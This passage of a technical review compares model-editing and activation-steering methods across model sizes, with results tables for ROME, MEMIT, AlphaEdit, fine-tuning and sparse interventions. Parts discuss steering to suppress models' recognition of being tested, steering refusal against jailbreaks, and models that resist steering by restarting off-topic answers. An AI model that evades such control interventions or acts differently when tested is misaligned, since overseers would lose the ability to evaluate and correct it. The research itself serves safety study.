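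In *Propagation and Pitfalls*, Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024) set a harder task. They edited Tülu models (LLaMA models trained to follow instructions) with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, then asked questions that require comparing, counting or sorting edited facts. For example, after swapping the records of the Chicago Blackhawks and the Pittsburgh Penguins, they asked which team had won more Stanley Cups. They scored each model by how often it switched to the new answer on questions it had answered correctly before the edits.

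| How the model received the new facts | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 31% | 45% | 55% |
| Fine-tuning | 14% | 11% | 12% |
| MEMIT | 3% | 6% | not run |

In all three rows the model reasoned step by step before answering. Larger models reasoned much better with facts they could read, but not with facts edited into their weights. Fine-tuning made the new sentences more probable than the old ones, but the models failed to bring them up while reasoning, as if they had memorized the sentences without learning what they mean. MEMIT did more damage. The share of responses whose answer followed from the cited facts fell from 87% to 15% at 7 billion parameters and from 90% to 15% at 13 billion. Hua and colleagues did not have enough memory to run MEMIT on the 33-billion model.

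Both results can be true because the tests differ. Cohen and colleagues discard failed edits and test whether the model can combine one new fact with what it already knows, which a better model ought to do better. The sports question needs several new facts at once. If a model recalls each edited fact 60% of the time, it recalls four of them together only 13% of the time, so poor recall can cancel any gain from better reasoning. The Pythia comparison measures whether the model still works after the edits.

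### Methods that limit the damage

AlphaEdit tries to prevent collapse by restricting where an edit can act. It finds directions in which ordinary keys have almost no component, called their null space, and projects the weight change so that it responds only to the part of a key that lies along those directions. If P is the projection, Δ the weight change and k₀ an ordinary key, then Pk₀ = 0 and

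(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀

so the layer's output for k₀ stays the same. The price is that the edited fact's own key must have some part in the null space. If that part is a tenth of the key's length, the weight change has to be ten times as large to produce the same correction.

Results differ sharply between models. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEdit to make 3,000 ZsRE edits on three models of nearly equal size. Their paper, *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, shares several authors with *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They measured general ability as an average over five tests, including MMLU, translation and school mathematics.

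| Model | Edit success | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 57.3% | 54.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.3% | 44.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.7% | 58.5% | 16.3% |

No comparison within one model family shows whether AlphaEdit's protection holds as models grow. Ren and colleagues measured 28% success on Llama 2 13B after a full series of ZsRE edits but could not get the method to work on Llama 2 7B. Cheng and colleagues did get it to work on the 7B model, so the method seems sensitive to settings or implementation, and the low success on the 13B model is not evidence that size caused it.

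Gu and colleagues proposed a simpler regularization method, called RECT, to reduce the damage they had measured. It keeps only the weight changes that are largest relative to the original weights. RECT doesn't prevent collapse over a long series of edits. After the same 3,000 edits, its success rate was below 10% on all three models. On Qwen3 14B, Ren and colleagues recorded 69% success for single edits and zero at the end of the series.

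### Thousands of edits in models of up to 72 billion parameters

Yang and colleagues got much better results from ordinary fine-tuning, which earlier work had dismissed as a weak baseline. Editing studies had usually trained on one fact until the model learned it, then moved to the next. With this method on Llama 3 8B and 1,000 ZsRE facts, success was 51% for the first 200 facts and 96% for the last 200, because later edits overwrote earlier ones. Cycling through all the facts several times, as normal training does, raised overall success from 75% to nearly 100%. Training on several facts at a time and changing only a small part of the network, usually one feed-forward matrix, then kept the model's general ability close to its original level.

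Yang and colleagues applied this method to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, making 1,000 edits to each. This is the best size comparison available. Success on the edited prompts was about 99% at every size, and general ability stayed within a few points of the original. But success on rephrased prompts fell from 83% at 7 billion parameters to about 78% at 14 billion, 68–70% at 32 billion and 65–68% at 72 billion, although Yang and colleagues call the performance stable.

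The drop may not come from size itself. Yang and colleagues searched for the best layer only in the 7-billion-parameter model, then used either the same layer number or the same relative depth in the others. With UltraEdit, a competing method, success was 44% at 7 billion parameters. At 14 billion it was 13% with the same layer number but 34% with the same relative depth. Yang and colleagues' own method gave nearly the same result with either choice at 14 billion, but a full search at 72 billion might still recover some of the loss. Training on varied wordings might also help. On another dataset, adding random lead-ins to each fact raised Qwen2.5 7B's success with altered prompts from 12% to 45%.

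The same method also inserted 100,000 facts into the 72-billion-parameter model. It succeeded on 99.8% of the edited prompts and 57.6% of rephrased ones, while the model's general ability score fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. For comparison, *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) tests 10,000 edits on models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues' method seems to work as well on real-world facts as on invented ones. On all three of their smaller models, it succeeded about 99% of the time on 3,000 facts from WikiBigEdit, a collection of over 500,000 questions and answers based on Wikipedia.

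These results are impressive, but the method largely avoids the problem of editing in sequence because it trains on all the facts together. To add a new fact, the developer adds it to the collection and trains again, which is practical when the collection is small compared with the original training data. The results don't show that a large model can absorb thousands of separate changes, each made without revisiting the others.

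The Qwen2.5 family may also tolerate weight edits unusually well. Fine-tuning all the weights on 3,000 ZsRE facts left the 7-billion-parameter version's general ability intact, at 59.1%, but cut Mistral 7B's from 44.8% to 16.1%. Yang and colleagues also used tests of general ability in place of the usual locality questions, so their results don't show whether changing where a 72-billion-parameter model places the Space Needle would also change where it places Pike Place Market.

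There is less evidence on mixture-of-experts models. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, with 96.3% success on edited prompts and 40.7% on rephrased ones. They edited a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of routing. The result is therefore similar to one from an ordinary model, and it doesn't show whether an edit to a single routed expert would affect only the tokens that expert processes.

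A reasoning model's own reasoning can also lead it away from an edited answer. Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B so that the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, became Dagobert. When asked who the father was, the model began with Dagobert, then wrote that Dagobert was the son of Clovis I, and finally answered Clovis I. After a series of edits, AlphaEdit's success rate was 46% on this model, compared with 69% on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The figures for the reasoning model seem to come from only 100 facts. A method that looks up the new facts and puts them in the prompt reached 90% on the same model, so the questions weren't too hard for it.

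### Which size trends have support

Size has different effects on different measures, and for most of them the evidence comes from one family and one or two methods.

| Measure | Comparison within one family | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|
| Success on edited prompts | Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B, fine-tuning | Flat, near 99% |
| Success on rephrased prompts | Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B, fine-tuning | Falls, possibly because of layer choice |
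| Implied facts after one edit | GPT-2, 345M to 1.5B, ROME | Rises |
| Reasoning with edited facts | Tülu, 7B to 33B, fine-tuning | No gain |
| General ability after ten edits | Pythia, 160M to 12B, ROME | No consistent trend |
| General ability after 1,000 edits | Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B, fine-tuning | Little loss at any size |
| Success after a long series of edits | Llama 2, 7B and 13B, ROME and MEMIT | Collapse at both sizes |

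The last row comes from Ren and colleagues, who found that ROME's success was below 1% and MEMIT's was zero on both models at the end of the series.

None of these experiments edits a model above 72 billion parameters or measures side effects on neighboring facts in a model above 20 billion. None compares models of equal size that differ only in how much they have learned, so the experiments don't separate the effect of size from that of capability.

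## Steering ordinary models of different sizes

Steering can't cause the lasting damage that builds up over a series of weight edits, but it is limited by the need to choose a suitable strength, a in the rule h′ = h + a·v. If a is too small, the model behaves as before, and if a is too large, it writes nonsense. Steering is useful only if some strength in between changes the behavior while keeping the text coherent.

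An online post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that this usable range may shrink to nothing as models become more capable. That would matter for safety testing, because some researchers hope to use steering to keep models from recognizing when they are being tested. Studies that compare steering across model sizes have produced conflicting results.

### The usable range of strengths

The effect of a given a depends on how long the steering vector is compared with the residual stream. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore measures strength as

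η = |a|·‖v‖ / r

where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector and r is the average length of the stream at that layer. Because of normalization, what later layers read depends mainly on the stream's direction. If v is perpendicular to h, the steered stream has a cosine of η/√(1 + η²) with the steering vector and 1/√(1 + η²) with the original stream. At η = 0.1 these are 0.10 and 0.995, so little has changed. At η = 1 both are 0.71. At η = 5 they are 0.98 and 0.20, and later layers receive mostly the steering vector and very little of the text. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), a study of steering through single neurons, reports that the first formula matched measurements in six models to two decimal places.

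*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests whether steering can cause misaligned behavior in Qwen3.5-27B. At steering strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent, but only one counted as misaligned. At strength 3, 63 answers were coherent, and at strength 5 only four were. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) explains mathematically how steering strength changes a model's predictions, but notes that people still choose the strength by trial and error.

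As steering strength increases, the intended effect usually rises and then falls. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors. The target trait was most visible at low to moderate strengths and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. Less coherent answers also tend to be less accurate. For steering with learned features, *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports a correlation between coherence and accuracy of about 0.30 in Llama models with both 8 and 70 billion parameters.

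Raj measures the usable range by choosing, for each behavior, the setting with the largest effect that keeps the drop in performance on three general tests within a set limit. Raj did this for seven behaviors in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then checked the chosen settings on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the settings still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit. This rose to 72.7% with a limit of three points and 76.8% with five.

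The one-point figure is probably too pessimistic. Raj requires the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the budget. With 1,500 questions, if steering changes 4% of the answers and half of the changes are improvements, that interval extends about one point below zero. But settings that passed all three tests could still damage abilities that the tests don't cover.

### Comparisons in Llama 2, Pythia and Gemma 3

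*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* tests the chat models on questions that each offer one answer that refuses a harmful request and one that complies. The experimenters added or subtracted a refusal vector at every layer in turn and recorded the largest change. They summarize the trend as

y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 at 7 billion, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. Nearly all of the fall is between the two smaller models, and there is almost none over the fivefold step to the largest. A curve with three adjustable numbers can also pass through almost any three falling points, so the good fit is no evidence for the formula.

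The fall may partly reflect how likely each model was to refuse before steering. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of refusing by 2. A model that refuses 90% of the time drops to 55%, but one that refuses 99% of the time drops only to 93%. The same change in log-odds therefore looks almost six times weaker in the second model. The study uses a similar argument to explain why subtracting the vector worked better than adding it at every size, since safety training had already pushed the models toward refusal and left little room for more. It explains the size trend by arguing that larger models "drown out" the vector with more computation after the steered layer, but it doesn't test this. It also doesn't measure coherence, so it can't show whether stronger steering would have worked in the larger models.

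The Pythia comparison suggests the opposite. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used 23 pairs of one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and measured how much a difference-in-means vector raised the probability of the target word.

| Pythia model | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts counted as steerable | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean rise in the target's probability (points) | 1.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

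Billa describes the second row as a 3.4-fold increase, which is correct for the first and last columns. But the 410-million-parameter model did as well as one 17 times its size, so the increase comes entirely from the weakness of the smallest model. The first row, which levels off at 2.8 billion parameters, counts the concepts Billa classes as steerable, not those that were successfully steered. Billa applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at intermediate layers and calls a concept steerable if the right word already comes first for more than 10% of prompts at the best layer. This measure predicts the measured effect well in the two largest models (a correlation of 0.86) but less well in the smallest (0.42). It also follows the model's own accuracy, so the larger models may have scored higher because they knew more of the answers, which would make the trend one of capability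 as much as size.

The most alarming result comes from the online post, for which Claude steered Gemma 3 models of several sizes toward calling the caracara an owl, although it is a falcon. The models were asked "What type of bird is a caracara?" and steered with the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. At each strength, the experiment measured how often the answer contained "owl" and how many of five simple Python problems the model still solved. The smaller models gave the false answer at strengths where they could still write code, but the larger ones became incoherent before they called the bird an owl. The three smallest models showed the same pattern on two more questions, about a capital city and a planet.

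Commenters raised several objections. The test used the simplest kind of steering, and one commenter recommended steering at more layers and asking more varied questions. Another suggested that larger models may represent concepts along curves, so a straight push moves the activations outside their normal range. The developer of a different method, which steers through the structure of the weight matrices, reported no clear limit in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. One commenter attributed steering resistance to self-repair, and the author likewise suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers and more redundant routes.

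The author accepts that a well-known fact is probably an unusually hard target, which could explain why steering worked so badly overall, but is worried that it got worse as the models got larger. The caracara vector has another weakness, since it pushes toward "owl" and away from "hawk" when the answer it has to displace is "falcon". The other two questions avoided this problem by using the right answer in the pair, but the author didn't run them on the larger models.

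### Why the comparisons disagree

The best test of the conflict is by Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* Their main experiment uses five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Like many studies, they first added the raw difference vector at one fixed strength and layer and measured the probability of the target word. The effect rose steadily with model size. But the length of the added vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the residual stream vector, with no clear relation to model size, so the steering was not equally strong across models.

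Wu and colleagues then set the steering strength as a fraction of the length of the residual stream vector. They chose the layer and the fraction using some of 24 concepts and tested them on the rest. They now measured how much steering toward a concept such as Paris raised the log-probability of Paris words relative to Tokyo words. Steering worked at every model size, and the effect changed by an estimated +0.31 per doubling of parameters, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73.

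There are about 4.5 doublings between the smallest and largest of these models, so the interval allows a total fall of about 0.5 or a rise of about 3.3. In five larger models from several families, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, the effect ranged from 4.5 to 22.9. A steep decline with size is therefore unlikely for this kind of target, though an increase remains possible. The Qwen3 models were trained separately and may differ in more than size. The experiment measured word probabilities on neutral prompts, not the coherence of long steered answers.

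Unequal strength explains only part of the trend. When Wu and colleagues kept the raw vector and the fixed layer but used the stricter comparison with a control word, the trend was no longer significant. The choice of layer also mattered. At a fixed layer two-thirds of the way through the network, the share of concepts that passed all the checks was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% from the smallest model to the largest, which looks like a decline. When they used other concepts to choose the layer and strength, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%.

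The best layer depends on the target. Wu and colleagues searched for the best layer and chose one about 80% of the way through every model, while refusal in Llama 2 responded most to steering at about 40%. Billa tried to make the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 answer "Paris" to questions about London. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, changed nothing. Steering at layer 22 of 26 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". A badly chosen layer could therefore make a factual target look impossible to steer, though it can't explain the Llama 2 result, because that study tried every layer.

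Steering also works better for some targets than others. Bas and Novak scored, from 0 to 100, how well a model's answers expressed a trait when it was steered and when it was simply asked to behave that way. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting. For impersonating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. They conclude that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but struggles to supply knowledge. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly reports that steering works more cleanly for broad targets than for finely specified ones in Qwen2.5 7B. Overriding a known fact is harder still, because the model already strongly favors an answer. Wu and colleagues used neutral prompts with no right answer to overcome, so their result and the Gemma 3 result can both be true.

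Better vectors and better ways of applying them can raise the upper end of the range. In an experiment with a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors made from more examples could be applied at greater strengths before quality collapsed. The owl vector came from a single pair of words. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), methods that train the intervention tended to give a better trade-off between effect and side effects than methods that only average activations, though none beat prompting. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares adding a vector at a fixed strength with two more controlled methods on Qwen3.6-27B. The fixed-strength method moved the activations much further than the other two, and the model's text became less coherent at higher strengths.

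There is less support for the idea that straight pushes fail because larger models represent concepts along curves. *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026) compared straight and curved paths for steering how far ahead a model looks, from one day to 500 years, in seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and with two kinds of prompt. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and prompt, the two paths produced almost equally natural internal states at every layer. The curved path had its clearest advantage in a 2-billion-parameter model and no advantage in the largest Qwen3 model. However, the paper tested only one concept and didn't examine the text that steered models write.

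Finally, Gemma may be a poor family to generalize from. *Leverage Is Not Reach* measured the strength at which output collapsed, relative to a baseline in each model, and found values near 1.5 for Qwen and Llama but only 0.31 for Gemma. Those figures are for single neurons, which steer less well than averaged vectors, but such a low limit would leave little room for any kind of steering. The low limit doesn't explain why the larger Gemma 3 models did worse than the smaller ones. I would still want that test repeated with good vectors and a proper search over layers before concluding that the range of usable strengths narrows as models grow.

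### Recovering while the steering is still on

A model can sometimes return to the user's question while the steering vector is still pushing it off topic. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) calls this endogenous steering resistance. The experimenters gave five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organize a closet, and added the direction of an unrelated feature to the model's activations at every generated token. The directions came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features. For each feature, the experimenters looked for the strength at which the model's first attempt scored 30 out of 100 on average. Claude 4.5 Haiku split each response wherever the model openly started again, for instance with "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

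In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions was turned on. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The first attempt scored 0. The second scored 75, losing points for an irrelevant mention of Snell's law.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and the three Gemma 2 models (2B, 9B and 27B) each recovered in under 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. Steering the 70B model with directions made from random Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on autoencoder features.

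The model might restart its answer because it detects the disturbance in its activations, or just because it reads its own off-topic text. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of off-topic steered responses and had the same model continue them with steering off. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, compared with 2% to 3% in matched runs with steering on. About 95% of these restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes the model less likely to restart and a restart less likely to improve the answer.

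Each on-topic sentence makes another more likely, so McKenzie and colleagues ran a second control to test how much this explains why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. For 447 recoveries, they scored the relevance of steered text under three conditions. The average was 8.7 with no on-topic text before it, and 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering and as long as the model's own correction. The text the model actually wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. On-topic context thus accounts for a little under half of the improvement. The rest may come from an internal mechanism, but the model's own correction may also simply be more useful context than a generic passage.

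The evidence for an internal mechanism comes from 26 autoencoder features that respond differently to matched and mismatched answers. Switching them off reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features of similar activity did not. On 20 new questions, switching off all 26 reduced recoveries from 5.0% to 3.8%, but with fewer than 240 responses in each condition, that is a drop from about 12 recoveries to 9. Switching off either of two subsets reduced recoveries at least as much. The features seem to contribute to recovery, but they are not a reliable detector of off-topic text as a group, because about half were no more active in off-topic text than in on-topic text.

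McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture or training. They tested only one large model, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 showed no sign of an intermediate rate. They also steered the 70-billion-parameter model at a layer 41% of the way through, compared with 48% to 62% for the others, and chose the earlier layer after seeing that it gave clearer results. Steering earlier leaves more layers to counteract the steering, so some of the difference may come from that choice. Their measure also misses cases where a model drifts back to the question without announcing it.

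This resistance is a small obstacle for now, since about 96% of responses showed no explicit recovery at a steering strength that ruined most first attempts. But it could become a larger one. When the prompt told the 70-billion-parameter model to get back on track if it noticed it was off-topic, the recovery rate rose to 14.8%, and the instruction had more effect on larger models than on smaller ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction produced more restarts, but the same share of them succeeded.

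### Inputs, tasks and combinations that defeat a vector

A steering vector that works on average can still make the desired answer less likely for many individual inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested 36 behaviors on Llama 2 7B Chat in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Steering had this opposite effect on about a third of the inputs, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior.

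The cause seems to be disagreement among the examples used to compute the vector. If 100 paired differences of length one point in random directions, their average has a length of only about 0.1 and resembles none of them. Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger and more reliable effects when the individual differences lined up with the average. Steering also worked better when the activations with and without the behavior formed clearly separate groups. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) also reports that separation predicts success across a range of settings.

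Bas and Novak found no such link in their 50 behaviors (a correlation of −0.05). The studies may have measured different things. Braun and colleagues compared the gap between the two groups with the spread inside each, while Bas and Novak used only the size of the gap. A wide gap helps little if the groups are so spread out that they still overlap.

Steering vectors also often have weaker effects on new tasks. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested 36 vectors for writing styles in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, made using short questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. When the same vectors were used for summaries and emails, many styles became much weaker, more often in summaries than in emails. A few became stronger, including the tweet style.

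Combining vectors was harder. With two vectors, the average expression of the two styles fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method. With four, most methods barely expressed the styles. The methods that kept the text coherent scale the vectors to equal length and then average them, so each of four styles gets a quarter of the strength. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the overall strength to compensate, but the usable range limits this. If n perpendicular vectors each need strength η, their sum has strength √n·η, so four styles need twice the total strength of one. If one style already needs more than half the maximum usable strength, four will exceed that maximum.

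Steering a model toward one behavior often changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering toward each of 67 behaviors affected the other 66 in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering toward behavior A could strengthen B, while steering toward B weakened A. The overlap between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so overlap alone can't predict this asymmetry.

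A successful vector may not be specific to its target. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered one Qwen and one Llama model to change verbs to the past tense and to translate into Spanish. They compared each steering vector with the change in activations that occurs naturally when the prompt shows the task correctly. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and they did almost nothing when scaled down to the natural length.

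Other directions might work just as well with pushes this large. Shih and colleagues scored the effect on a scale where 1 is the gain from copying in the correct activations at every remaining layer. In Llama, the intended vector scored 0.82, and no other direction of equal length scored above 0.09. In Qwen, the intended vector scored 0.54, while three others, including the vector for a different task, scored 0.61 to 0.67, and a random direction scored 0.18. Someone who tested only the intended vector in Qwen would have mistaken it for the specific direction that controls the past tense. Shih and colleagues picked one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so these figures don't show how common the problem is.

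### Steering frontier models

Most of these reliability results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none of those studies compares sizes. The largest model in the studies that do compare sizes is the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Billa cites a 2026 Anthropic study that found directions for 171 emotion concepts in a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and showed that they affect its behavior, so simple directions still worked in a leading model from September 2025. But emotions are closer to the personality traits that steer well than to the known facts that steer badly, and a result from one model can't show whether the usable range is wider or narrower than in smaller models.

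## Finding editable features after ordinary training

Researchers looking for better places to intervene in an ordinarily trained network have tried directions that a second network learns, small sets of the model's own units, and single neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers turned to learned features because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is therefore not a natural unit for human understanding.

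A sparse autoencoder learns a new set of units from a model's activations. It takes an activation vector x, computes a strength fᵢ(x) for each feature in a large dictionary, and rebuilds the vector from the features that are active:

x̂ = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant offset. To train it, researchers run the original model on a large amount of text, record the activations, and adjust the autoencoder to reduce

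‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes active features. The directions have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the second penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Some versions use a threshold or count the active features instead. Training the autoencoder doesn't change the original model's weights.

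To steer a model with a feature, a researcher looks for one that is active on text about the desired concept and uses its direction dᵢ as the steering vector. Once the dictionary exists, steering toward another concept doesn't require a new set of contrasting prompts.

In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) compared feature steering with a simpler method, difference-in-means vectors, on Gemma 2 2B. They steered the model toward nine topics, such as weddings and London, and scored its output by multiplying a topic score by a coherence score, each between 0 and 1. At the best strength for each topic, feature steering averaged 0.13 and difference-in-means vectors averaged 0.22. Feature steering scored higher on only two topics.

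Part of the trouble is that researchers label a feature by the text that activates it, which can differ from the text it makes the model write. One of the model's features was active on the names of months, but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. It turned out to respond only to months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next.

Chalnev and colleagues therefore chose vectors by their effects. They steered the model with 50,000 vectors, ran the resulting text back through the autoencoder, and fitted a linear formula that predicts which features each vector strengthens. The autoencoder was useful mainly for measuring what the vectors did. They then used the formula to build a vector that strengthens the target feature and few others. This raised the average score to 0.36, and the score for London from 0.01 with the plain feature to 0.54.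 Results on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 were broadly similar, though difference-in-means vectors sometimes did better there.

### Readable features and useful ones

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares steering methods on hundreds of concepts. It takes the concepts from autoencoder features in Gemma 2 models, which ought to favor autoencoders. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how strongly the concept appears, how well the answer follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single zero makes the score zero. In the original comparison, prompting did best, fine-tuning came next, and autoencoder features were not competitive.

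*Mind the Performance Gap* compared feature steering with prompting on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Steering changed the target behavior somewhat more at both sizes, but it also made the answers much less accurate and coherent.

More interpretable features don't reliably fix this. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Xu Wang and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak link between how interpretable an autoencoder's features are and how well they steer the model. The month feature fits this finding, since it is easy to interpret but has an unexpected effect.

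*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows more generally that a direction has no fixed meaning apart from the strength at which it is applied, so an editor has to test the exact intervention they plan to use. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained pairs of vectors that each steer toward their own task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated one. Because he trained the vectors to behave this way, they don't show how often it happens by accident.

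### Changing only a few units

A steering vector usually changes every number in the residual stream. Changing only a few units might disturb less.

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) search for such units among the outputs of the attention heads. They call each number in those outputs a neuron, although these are not feed-forward neurons. For a task such as naming a country's capital, they run the model on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none, and measure the difference in each neuron's average activation. They multiply this difference by a gradient to estimate how much the same change would help the model answer without examples. The method starts with the most promising neurons, then repeatedly revises the selection and adjusts each neuron's strength, because the neurons' effects interact.

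The experiments covered 12 tasks on Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B. Changing 64 neurons, less than 0.1% of the total, gave average accuracies of 86% to 98%, depending on the model and type of task. The baseline was function vectors, which average the outputs of attention heads that matter across many tasks. Even at the best layer for each task, their average accuracy was 33% to 63% on Llama and Qwen. Without the repeated adjustment, the sparse method averaged 53% to 74%, so much of its advantage comes from that optimization.

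On AxBench, 64 neurons did about as well as standard steering vectors, but the chosen sets were not very specific to their concepts. Ernst and colleagues examined sets of 256 neurons for 150 concepts in Gemma 2 9B, and 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets. So on average, at least a quarter of each set consisted of neurons that help with almost any concept. An optimized intervention can also succeed in a place the model doesn't normally use for the task, as Wang and Veitch found with random attention heads.

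None of these scores measures whether the model's other behavior stays the same. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, with interventions at up to eight places in GPT-2 small and in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The side-effect test measured the change in next-word probabilities on 32 separate prompts by KL divergence, with a limit of 0.001. For a choice between two equally likely words, that limit allows a shift of about 2 percentage points.

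Interventions on multiple-choice answers in the 4-billion-parameter model had average divergences between 0.11 and 0.58. Even the lowest corresponds to a shift of about 22 points in the two-word example. Steering sentiment in GPT-2 small caused much less divergence, between 0.006 and 0.012, but still exceeded the limit in every run. Only the refusal interventions in the 1.7-billion-parameter model ever stayed within the average limit. One method did so in four of eight runs, but no method reached the intended level of refusal in any run.

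Zhang's selection method can include a penalty for side effects, but the multiple-choice and refusal experiments did not use it, so a search that included the penalty might do better. Still, these experiments show that an intervention in only a few places can have wide effects.

The multiple-choice interventions also failed on new questions, producing about 2% of the intended change when everything stayed fixed. They produced about 99% when Zhang kept the chosen places but refitted the strengths using the desired answers to the new questions.

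### From a steering vector to small weight edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to decide which weights to change. They compute a difference-in-means vector v for the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer. For each attention head and feed-forward neuron, they then measure g, the cosine between v and that unit's average output. A unit with a large positive g already pushes toward the behavior, and one with a large negative g pushes against it. The change to the unit's output weights is

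ΔW = λ·v̂k̂ᵀ

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where v̂ is v scaled to length one and k̂ is the input direction to which the unit's output along v is most sensitive. The settings ρ and α control the size and sparsity of the edit. With ρ = 0.3 and α = 0.5, a unit with g = 0.3 gets λ = 1, a unit with g = −0.3 gets λ = −1, and any unit with g between −0.15 and 0.15 stays as it was.

For an input h, the edit adds λ(k̂ᵀh)v̂ to the unit's output. This is steering along v̂ with a strength that depends on the input, built into the weights. In a widely discussed edit, GPT-6 Astra made Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics by rewriting some of its feed-forward weights. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, points out that this edit was likewise equivalent to pushing the activations along a fixed direction by an amount that depended on their current values.

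Sun and colleagues tried to make models refuse harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, or prefer true answers to plausible false ones. They measured side effects by average accuracy on three tests of mathematics, programming and common sense.

| Model and target | Target score before | After | Other abilities before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, refusal | 49.9% | 88.2% | 35.5% | 28.0% |
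| Llama 2 70B Chat, refusal | 66.6% | 97.0% | 51.8% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, refusal | 73.9% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, truthfulness | 40.3% | 53.1% | 65.8% | 62.7% |

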